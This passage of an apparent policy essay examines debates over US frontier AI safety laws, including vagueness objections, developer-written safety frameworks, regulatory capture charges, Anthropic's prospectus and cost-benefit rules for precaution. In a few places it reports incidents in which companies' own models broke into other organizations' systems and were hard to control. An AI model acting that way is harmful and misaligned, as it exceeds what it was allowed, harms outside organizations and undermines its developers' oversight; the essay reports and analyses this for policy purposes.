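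Companies were blunter. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, warned in a letter signed by more than 140 tech companies that the bill's terms could become "fodder for judges to interpret however they like", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained that the bill explained "reasonable assurance" only by saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty. Some criticism came from Wiener's own party. A letter to him published by the House Science Committee Democrats supported regulating "demonstrable risks", but objected that the bill relied on official guidance and standard tests that didn't exist yet.

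SB 53 asks for much less, but trade groups still called it vague. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said it was "untethered to measurable standards" and criticized its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" in a statement quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*.

As of August 2025, the bill would have required companies to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, noted that this would cover an employee who got access through a clerical error and changed nothing (BSA 2025). It also asked whether the 15 days for reporting an incident began when a company suspected one, reasonably believed one had occurred, or confirmed it.

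The version Newsom signed a month later counts unauthorized access only if it results in death or injury, so the clerical error no longer qualifies. The deadline still runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves BSA's other question open. Legislators can easily act on complaints this specific, but a complaint that the whole law is vague doesn't identify any wording to change.

### The constitutional test

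Andreessen Horowitz also warned that vague laws "may be unconstitutional". Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a court can strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it however they like. Courts are strictest about this when a law carries prison time or restricts speech.

Courts are more lenient about vagueness in economic regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance requiring a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court reasoned that a business can be expected to read the relevant law before it acts, and may be able to ask the authorities what it means. It also said that courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe.

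Andreessen Horowitz cited three vagueness cases to Wiener. *United States v. Davis* concerned prison sentences for gun crimes, *FCC v. Fox* concerned what broadcasters may air, and *Butcher v. Knudsen* concerned the registration of political committees. All three fall in areas where courts are strictest about vagueness, and none involved a safety duty on a manufacturer. The one reason to cite them was that SB 1047 then required developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, which is a crime. But Wiener (2024) had already pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury requires more than a bad prediction.

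*Johnson v. United States* (2015) looks like the worst Supreme Court precedent for AI safety laws, because it was about the word "risk". Federal law set a 15-year minimum sentence for certain people who illegally possessed a gun and had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offenses. It defined violent felonies to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Court struck that clause down as too vague. A ban on releasing models that pose "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" might seem to have the same defect.

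But the Court's main complaint was that judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a defendant's crime and decide how dangerous that was, rather than look at what he had actually done. Justice Scalia's opinion distinguished this from the many laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct". The Court did not doubt that those laws were constitutional.

The original RAISE Act would have been mostly on the safe side of this line, because a judge would have examined a particular model and its developer's tests and safeguards, and the penalty would have been a fine. The Court objected that judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk or to know how much was too much, and the first objection still applies. There is real evidence about a frontier model, but experts disagree about how to turn it into an estimate. That probably isn't enough to make a civil law unconstitutional,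 but it is a good reason for a legislature to write clearly, since a constitutional law can still leave developers guessing for years.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has argued in court that two state AI laws are too vague, though neither law is about catastrophic risk. One of them, California's AB 2013, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the company argued that it couldn't tell whether it could just name "the Internet" as a source or had to list particular websites.

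On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* gives two reasons for his ruling on vagueness. The statute lists what the summary must include, and xAI had understood the requirements well enough to challenge them. The second reason is weak, because a company can understand a law well enough to see that it is unclear. The first suggests that people drafting AI laws can make an open phrase much safer by adding a list after it.

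xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company's other main argument, that forced disclosure violates its freedom of speech, is a much greater threat to SB 53 and to the New York and Illinois laws. A ruling that AB 2013 is vague would probably affect only AB 2013. A broad ruling on speech could endanger nearly any law that makes companies publish information. Lawmakers who replace an open-ended safety duty with a disclosure duty may therefore avoid one constitutional challenge and invite another.

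The other lawsuit, which xAI filed in April 2026, is closer to the dispute over SB 1047. It challenges a Colorado law that requires developers to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from discrimination by AI systems, as National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains. xAI claims that Colorado's failure to define essential terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" "invites arbitrary enforcement", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but its own complaint is about equal protection.

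### Would the same objections defeat any law?

Peter Salib (2025) replied to Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is skeptical of most AI regulation and admires all three writers. He argues that their criticisms, which he doesn't call wrong, turn too easily into objections to "literally any law", because every law has some terms open to interpretation, every regulator is short of resources and every fine hurts small companies more than large ones.

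He adds that open standards have an advantage when nobody knows the best precautions yet, because a rule that required today's best-known safeguard might lock in a poor one. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, companies would have chosen from thousands of possible safeguards and could have switched as they learned more. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* also points out that AI developers already have a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so SB 1047 mostly clarified what that duty meant for them.

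Salib's charge fits some of the critics well. Y Combinator objected to SB 1047's vague words, but also to its exact computing threshold, because "specific metrics" might soon be out of date. Lekas called SB 53 both vague and "overly prescriptive", and BSA made the same two complaints. The two complaints can both be true, since a law can dictate in detail what a safety document must contain and still be unclear about when a developer has to act on it. But it is hard to see what wording a legislature could use to satisfy a critic who rejects numbers because they will go out of date and also rejects adjectives because they are open to interpretation.

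In July 2024 Wiener wrote that anyone who thought particular language was unclear should "suggest alternative language", and that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had yet sent him a detailed proposal. The section on vagueness in Andreessen Horowitz's reply a month later listed several undefined terms, including "outputs" and "influence", but offered no replacements.

The charge fits Ball and Rozenshtein less well. Their argument that "reasonable" has no settled meaning for AI wouldn't work against a law about car brakes or restaurant kitchens, where the word does have one. They also said what they wanted instead: federal technical standards and, in the meantime, a presumption that the user rather than the developer is responsible for misuse, unless evidence in a particular case shows otherwise. Frazier likewise wants technical standards that experts have agreed on, within a federal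 system.

Their position is weak on timing, because if nobody knows which precautions are reasonable, a federal agency doesn't know either, and companies have less reason to find out while no law requires it. Ball and Rozenshtein suggest that if the first carmakers had faced a duty to meet reasonable safety standards without guidance, the result might have been "no cars at all". Yet New York's highest court held Buick responsible in 1916 for failing to inspect a defective wheel, fifty years before Congress provided for federal car safety standards, and the industry survived. The example doesn't settle the matter, because a defective wheel is much easier to recognize than an unsafe model.

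Salib argued in 2025 that the critics were rejecting decent state bills for the sake of a better federal one that nobody was offering, but by July 2026 there was a serious federal proposal. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, though he thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The critics can now compare state laws with actual federal text. But federal bills can also contain vague terms, and a developer could ask all of Frazier's questions about the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act.

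### Developers write their own standard

SB 53 avoids most of these questions by having developers write the standard themselves. Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it protects its model weights, and who in the company checks that all this is done. The law doesn't set the thresholds. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, notes that developers must update the framework every year. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

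This is a good answer to the complaint that developers can't tell what the law requires. A company that has promised to test whether each new model can help with bioweapons knows that it must run that test. New York adopted much the same approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the final RAISE Act as close to a "carbon copy" of SB 53, and lists the bar on releasing models with unreasonable risks among the stricter requirements of the original bill. The critics largely won this argument, and lawmakers made the duties clearer mainly by requiring less of developers.

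The regulated company now decides how demanding the standard is. A framework could commit a developer to "appropriate safeguards" if a model shows "concerning capabilities", which would be no clearer than the words Frazier attacked. Vague wording worries a developer when it is in a statute, but in the developer's own framework it offers protection, because nobody can easily show that the developer broke its promise. Critics who want a stronger law also call SB 53 vague. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) measured it against ten principles for governing AI and found only "partial or vague alignment".

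SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The changes can be large. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known document of this kind, had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

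The revision didn't test SB 53, because the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and Anthropic has a separate document for the California law, its Frontier Compliance Framework. But SB 53 would have let Anthropic make the same change to that framework, whereas a company can't repeal a duty set by the legislature. Another problem with making promises enforceable, which the two documents illustrate, is that a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document.

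There are decent arguments for letting companies revise their frameworks. If nobody knows the best precautions, the first frameworks will contain mistakes, and developers should be able to correct them. A promise to pause that binds only the most careful company may also let a less careful one take the lead. Because companies have to publish their changes, outsiders can object to them. Whether objections have any effect depends on customers, journalists and legislators, since the attorney general can punish a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it.

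Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether a company is following its framework, because most of the evidence is inside the company. SB 53 helps a little by extending legal protection for employees who report problems, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Little is known so far about how officials will enforce these laws, since California's took effect only in January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

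### Auditors, agencies and courts

Illinois' annual audits are meant to let outsiders check whether a company has done what it promised. When the RAISE Act still required audits, Frazier doubted that there were enough qualified auditors. He also feared that courts in different states would interpret similar laws differently, so that each company would face a series of state-specific auditors. BSA argued that AI auditing is too immature because auditors have no agreed standards like those accountants use. But even Ball, who opposed SB 1047, thought annual audits might be a good idea in the long run.

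The shortage of auditors exists partly because few people will train for the job until someone has to hire them, and Illinois has left time for that training by starting its audits in 2028. The lack of standards is more serious. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can catch a broken promise but not a weak one. Still, the auditor has to decide whether the company kept each promise, which is hard when the promise is vague, so companies that want a clean report will have some reason to write promises an auditor can check.

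Someone has to interpret a general law, and critics have objected to judges, agencies and prosecutors doing it. An agency could define the terms for everyone in advance and change them as the technology changes. Developers could also ask it what the law requires, and the chance to ask was one of the Supreme Court's reasons for being lenient with economic regulation. But Ball predicted that the agency originally proposed in SB 1047 would be short of experts and open to political pressure, and Andreessen Horowitz objected that the agency could change the bill's thresholds without limits on its discretion. In New York, where the attorney general would have decided which cases to bring, Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to her "extraordinary discretion" over what counts as an unreasonable risk.

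The federal drafts of late 2026 would partly address this problem by having the Commerce Department set standards. Ball and Rozenshtein wanted technical standards to come from the department's standards institute, NIST, because it has more AI expertise than any other agency. Having a federal agency set the standards would also spare developers from having to satisfy several states. But the agency would still have to come up with standards that nobody had in 2024.

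Courts usually decide after something has gone wrong, when they have a specific model and evidence to examine. This process is slow, and a developer may learn what "reasonable" meant only when it loses its case. Courts may also face the question without any new statute. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on November 12, 2026, to halt further development.

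During the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic proposed amendments that offered one way to help the courts. On Ball's reading, which others dispute, the amendments would have made liability depend largely on a company's safety plan. A developer would have been liable if its model caused a critical harm and its plan was weaker than those of its peers. Wiener's final version made the plan only one of many things a court could consider, a change Ball regretted.

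Comparing a developer with its peers gives a court a standard that no single company controls, and courts can now draw on the frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. Courts in negligence cases already treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, though they aren't bound by it. After several years of published frameworks, "reasonable care" could have much of the content that Ball and Rozenshtein found missing. But the comparison fails if all the companies lower their standards together, because each will look as careful as the rest. Anthropic's new policy makes its willingness to pause depend on how far ahead of competitors it is, and this failure will follow if every developer reasons the same way.

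Strict liability would make developers liable for harm their models caused even if they had taken care, so the law would not need the word "reasonable." An article in Lawfare recommended adding it to SB 1047's duties. But a court would still have to decide whether the model had caused the harm, and a power company suing over the phishing email would again have to argue about what the attacker could have done without ChatGPT.

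## The case that the companies' warnings cannot be taken at face value

Courts, auditors and agencies would depend heavily on what developers tell them about their own models. Many critics consider developers unreliable sources because they profit from the technology they warn about. Two groups with very different politics make this objection. One, mostly Republican officials, suspects the companies want regulation for their own benefit. The other thinks talk of extinction helps companies escape stricter rules.

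### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's AI czar, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for instance through rules that only large firms can afford to follow. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also said the company was responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

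The charge doesn't fit the state laws very well. SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers, and a start-up that builds its product on someone else's model doesn't have to publish a safety framework. A start-up that hopes to train its own frontier model would have more reason to worry. Other large companies fought the bill that came before SB 53, so Sacks's theory can explain at most why Anthropic behaved differently.

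President Trump made a different argument on September 14, 2026, two days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development. He wrote that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) reproduces the posts. Trump meant the question to cast suspicion on the executives, but his premise contradicts Sacks's. If strong regulation would ruin the companies, they have no obvious commercial reason to ask for it and may be asking because they are worried.

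Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. RedState's *Trump* (2026) reports that in June his administration had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national-security grounds. The administration evidently thought those models were dangerous in the wrong hands, but someone can believe that and still consider an AI takeover a fantasy.

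Several House Republicans shared the president's suspicion that week. Brad Knott of North Carolina said he distrusted big businesses that "want to leverage big government to suppress competition" (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*). Troy Downing of Montana, a former software entrepreneur, pointed out that any executive "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work at his own company, and concluded that "there's something else going on there". But Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, disagreed with his colleagues about the urgency and warned of a "Chernobyl moment".

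The obvious reply to Downing is that an executive who fears being overtaken can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone while refusing to be the first to stop. But competition doesn't prevent a company from delaying one dangerous model or spending more on safety, and Downing could reasonably judge the executives by whether they do.

### The charge of weakened standards

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) begins its criticism with the history of nuclear power. It describes the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for analyzing the risks of nuclear plants. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the size of a risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it people must accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for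 every 10,000 people, which he compared to the ordinary risks of daily life.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies invoke an arms race with China and "speculative 'existential' risks" to justify putting AI into military and other critical systems quickly, without showing that it meets the limits other equipment has to meet. They say the companies also borrow engineers' terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and give them looser meanings. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism".

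They are writing about national security, but SB 53 has the same weakness because it lets each developer choose its own capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic has told investors it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Starr would have had someone other than the developer make that decision.

Starr's limit also shows how strange the companies' position is. Evan Hubinger estimates a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which gives every person alive about a 1% risk of death each year, 100 times Starr's upper limit. By the same arithmetic, the median expert's estimate in the 2022 forecasting tournament was about four times the limit, and the median superforecaster's was about half of it. The comparison is rough, because Starr was writing about power plants and the forecasters didn't spread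 the risk evenly over the years. Still, a regulator who believed Hubinger and applied nuclear standards would have to refuse a license.

Belief in existential risk doesn't by itself lead to weaker standards. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strongest against companies that use the belief as a reason to hurry. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the standards are missing. As they say, governments never agreed on how much AI risk is acceptable, and companies could have filled that gap without mentioning extinction.

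A related complaint is that warnings about the future draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. The columnist Michael Hiltzik thinks the industry wants this. A summary of one of his columns, included in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), describes apocalyptic fears as a distraction from "present-day harms — just as its promoters hope".

Work on catastrophic risk does not seem to have badly distracted lawmakers from AI's present harms. In 2024, the year of SB 1047, Colorado passed its law on discrimination by AI systems and California passed its law on training data. Congress has done much less about present harms, and a bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly. However, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes a Congress that has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies at all, and that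 reluctance explains the delay without any distraction. Warnings about extinction may still take up research money or time in hearings. That would be a reason to divide attention better, but it wouldn't show whether the warnings are true.

### What a motive can show

Both groups argue that the warnings deserve little weight because the companies profit from them and because they are too vague to check. Those two reasons are often correct. At the price of Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, its seven co-founders held shares worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). One of them, the chief executive Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* explains that he meant anything from destabilized social systems to severe misuse or threats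 to human existence.

A motive doesn't make a claim false, though. A company's warning is evidence of danger if the company would be less likely to give it when there is no danger. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 2% chance that the danger is real. She expects the company to warn her if it is, and thinks there is an even chance of a warning if it isn't. Hearing the warning should raise her estimate to about 4%. If she thinks the company would warn her either way, her estimate should stay at 2%. Her distrust gives her no reason to lower it, so she would need other evidence to call the danger a hoax.

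A company's motives matter more when nobody else can check its claims. Developers can test models that outsiders have never seen, and they choose which results to publish. According to Delo.ua's *CEO Anthropic розкрив ризики ШІ та підходи до безпечного використання моделей*, Amodei has answered the accusation of "safety theater" by saying that people can already verify some of Anthropic's claims, while others depend on the future. Legislators could reasonably give much more weight to the claims that people can already verify.

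The skeptics have financial interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* points out that Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show he spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other technology companies. These interests don't make them wrong about AI, just as Amodei's shares don't make him wrong.

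### Warnings that cost something

People with less to gain have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio don't run companies that sell frontier models, but they can't see most of what happens inside those companies. A departing employee has often seen more, and no longer depends on the employer for a salary. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned with his warning.

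Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving that problem would mean getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend even when the systems are far more capable than people. His statement is hard to see as marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. These statements are good evidence that some insiders are sincerely afraid, but weaker evidence that they are right, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take such jobs, and colleagues can all make the same mistake.

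The companies have also given up time and probably revenue. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A lead in this industry may last only months, so a company that was only pretending to worry would probably have found a way to do so that set it back less.

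But the pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own models had broken into other organizations' systems. A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might also have paused. The pauses were also short, and the companies were reacting to trouble controlling existing models. The pauses are fairly good evidence that the companies take this trouble seriously, but much weaker evidence of what executives believe about extinction.

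Other facts fit the skeptics' reading better. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and it has drafted a federal bill that would override state law. It also disclosed that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Nobody knows what the right share is, but 6% seems low for a company that considers extinction a real possibility.

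However, the draft bill is awkward for Sacks because it would displace state laws, and he had accused Anthropic of promoting them. A company might support state laws until it can get a federal law it prefers. But if supporting state laws and trying to displace them both count as proof of regulatory capture, the accusation is as hard to check as the companies' warnings.

### What Anthropic told investors

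Anthropic's share prospectus is a useful test because a company can be sued for what it puts in one. In the prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic wrote that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

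US securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the important risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company and its directors if the registration statement misstates or leaves out important facts. Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI argued that existential risk had until then been "unusually cheap" for the company to discuss, and that Anthropic would now have to put its beliefs in a document its officers and directors sign.

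Investors who lose money rarely sue a company for having been too gloomy, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) notes that companies often use the risk sections of their filings to prevent shareholder lawsuits. Anthropic had talked about catastrophe for years and could hardly leave it out of its prospectus. A company can also list a risk without estimating how likely it is. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's directors expect a catastrophe.

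Securities law is stricter about events that have already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for presenting a data-security risk as hypothetical when, they alleged, the company already knew of a serious problem. An AI company whose models have attacked outsiders would take a legal risk by telling investors only that such attacks "could" occur.

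According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's filing mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger "quite a lot" and tries to sound like a normal business. If Anthropic profits by frightening people, it might have been expected to play up the danger when asking investors for money. A cynic could reply that Anthropic emphasizes danger to lawmakers and safety to customers, and reassures investors. But cautious lawyers would write much the same filing for an entirely sincere company.

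The warnings did not seem to put investors off. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The rise is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on a bet against the company. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

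### Compulsory disclosure

A prospectus exists to protect investors, so it covers deaths mainly as a threat to the business. Investors who dislike what they read can sell their shares, but they can't outvote Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A developer that hasn't offered shares to the public doesn't have to publish a prospectus.

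SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents, whether or not they sell shares, and a law could also make them disclose the share of computing power they devote to safety. This information could help skeptics show that the companies' warnings have little basis, or help people who believe the warnings persuade the skeptics. The Straits Times reported in September that senators from both parties were working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them. Khlaaf and Myers West would want more, since someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. But Starr's division of labor also needs estimates that regulators can check before they set a limit.

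SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Skeptics could use this provision because it covers overstating a danger as well as understating it. A company that invented a danger to win favorable regulation could face a penalty, although the attorney general would probably need its internal records to prove the case.

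## The case for legislating before the danger is precise

Legislators can learn more about the danger by requiring companies to publish risk assessments, but they have to vote on that requirement before they can read the assessments. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, warns governments about this problem, often called the evidence dilemma. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, quotes the warning. Measures that governments adopt early, on limited evidence, may be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence and AI abilities then improve suddenly, society may be unprepared and it may be too late to limit the damage.

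The dilemma alone doesn't favor either course. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, gives the argument for waiting in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He says unknown probabilities often become known as information comes in. He also points out that until 2023, White House guidance let agencies postpone a decision when data were missing, but warned that delay had costs too. An agency that lacks the data to decide usually can't calculate those costs either.

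Waiting also helps less when the evidence won't become available on its own. Companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models, and SB 53 was meant to make them disclose some of it. Amendments from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied this approach even to emergency shutdowns. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, while the July 2025 draft of SB 53, as amended, would have required them only to disclose whether they could.

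### Planning for the worst case

Tokson imagines government scientists telling the head of their agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians, but that they can't put a precise number on the risk. He thinks only a radical libertarian would want the agency to wait for the number. His reason is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with an example that Sunstein quotes. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot, and if you choose B, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Choosing B is sensible if you know nothing about the odds, but you might prefer A if you knew that it was almost certain to pay $100 and that B was almost certain to bring the slap.

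For AI, the worst result of leaving developers alone is a catastrophe, while the worst result of regulating them seems to be slower progress and wasted money. Tokson concludes that regulation is better than doing nothing or waiting to see, and he called SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. He accepts that legislators could still reject a law if they thought the benefits lost would outweigh the harm prevented, but he denies that uncertainty alone is enough to rule a law out.

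This argument is in some tension with Tokson's use of expert surveys. Maximin is meant for people who can't assign probabilities, but Tokson also cites experts who put the risk at 10% or more. If those estimates are reliable, legislators should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of maximin. The best way to reconcile the two is to use the surveys only to show that the threat is credible, which Gardiner requires before applying maximin. The surveys may be good enough for that even if nobody should trust the exact figure.

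A bigger problem is that maximin ignores everything except the worst case. John Rawls, the philosopher who made the rule famous, recommended it only when the chooser can't assign probabilities, the risky option has outcomes he could hardly accept, and he cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees. AI arguably meets only the first two conditions, because people care a great deal about new medicines and higher incomes. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains".

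Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reply that many of those gains come with harms, as when economic growth puts people out of work, and that regulating AI doesn't mean banning it. They add that human life is already very valuable, and people will go on inventing things without super-capable AI. They also think there is a moral duty to err on the side of caution, especially since later generations could still choose to speed up. This last point is the strongest, because extinction would remove that choice.

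Arbel and colleagues' remaining reply is weaker. They say that if an asteroid or a deadly pandemic threatened humanity, governments could relax the rules and use AI against it. But a government can't use a system that nobody has built. They anticipate this objection in a footnote and answer that it can't justify avoiding all regulation. They are right, but the objection might justify avoiding the licensing system they want.

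### Limits on the cost of precaution

For two decades, Sunstein has defended a narrower rule, which he called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005). He argues that when nobody can assign probabilities to catastrophic risks, it makes sense for regulators to identify the worst-case scenarios and try to eliminate the worst of them.

His 2024 essay applies this to AI and says more about the downsides of precaution. He argues that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and the precaution doesn't involve extremely large losses. He imagines a society that faces many catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities and many lesser ones with known probabilities of up to 90%. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the catastrophic hazards and have nothing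 left to prevent an extremely bad event that is almost certain to happen.

Some economists deny that there are unknown probabilities. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal how likely they think it is. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers. Those choices reveal something about what the dogs expect, but don't show that they have good information. Similarly, a legislator who votes against an AI bill reveals roughly how dangerous she thinks AI is, but her vote isn't evidence that she is right.

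Sunstein concedes that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often at least give a range. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power, but Sunstein says both examples now look "badly out of date".

Given his limits on cost, maximin most clearly supports precautions that cost almost nothing, which hardly anyone needs a decision rule to accept. The rule is controversial when applied to expensive precautions, such as a strict licensing system. Maximin therefore supports a law like SB 53 quite well, but most people who accept that argument could have supported the law without it.

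### A break-even calculation

Lawmakers can use break-even analysis, which asks how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a law to be worth its cost. It works even if nobody knows the exact probability. Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt it without knowing where in that range the benefits lie. The same method can also justify leaving a technology alone. If some use of AI does $500 million of harm and its benefits are at least $600 million, a ban would be a mistake.

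The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a probability *p* that AI will cause a loss *L* over the next ten years, and a law would reduce that probability by a fraction *r*. The law's expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*. If the law costs *C* over the same period, it pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

so the break-even probability is *C*/(*rL*).

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a $1 trillion loss, and a law would reduce the risk by 5%. A disclosure law that costs $200 million would break even if the probability of the loss were 0.4%. A licensing system that costs $20 billion would break even at 40%.

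Suppose a legislator's advisers can't agree whether the probability is 1% or 10%. She can vote on either law without settling their dispute, because the disclosure law is worth passing even at 1% and the licensing system isn't worth passing even at 10%. The dispute would matter for a law costing $2.5 billion, which breaks even at 5%. A cheap law therefore requires much less precision about the danger than an expensive one, and "the probability is too uncertain" is a good objection only to laws whose break-even point falls within the range of reasonable estimates.

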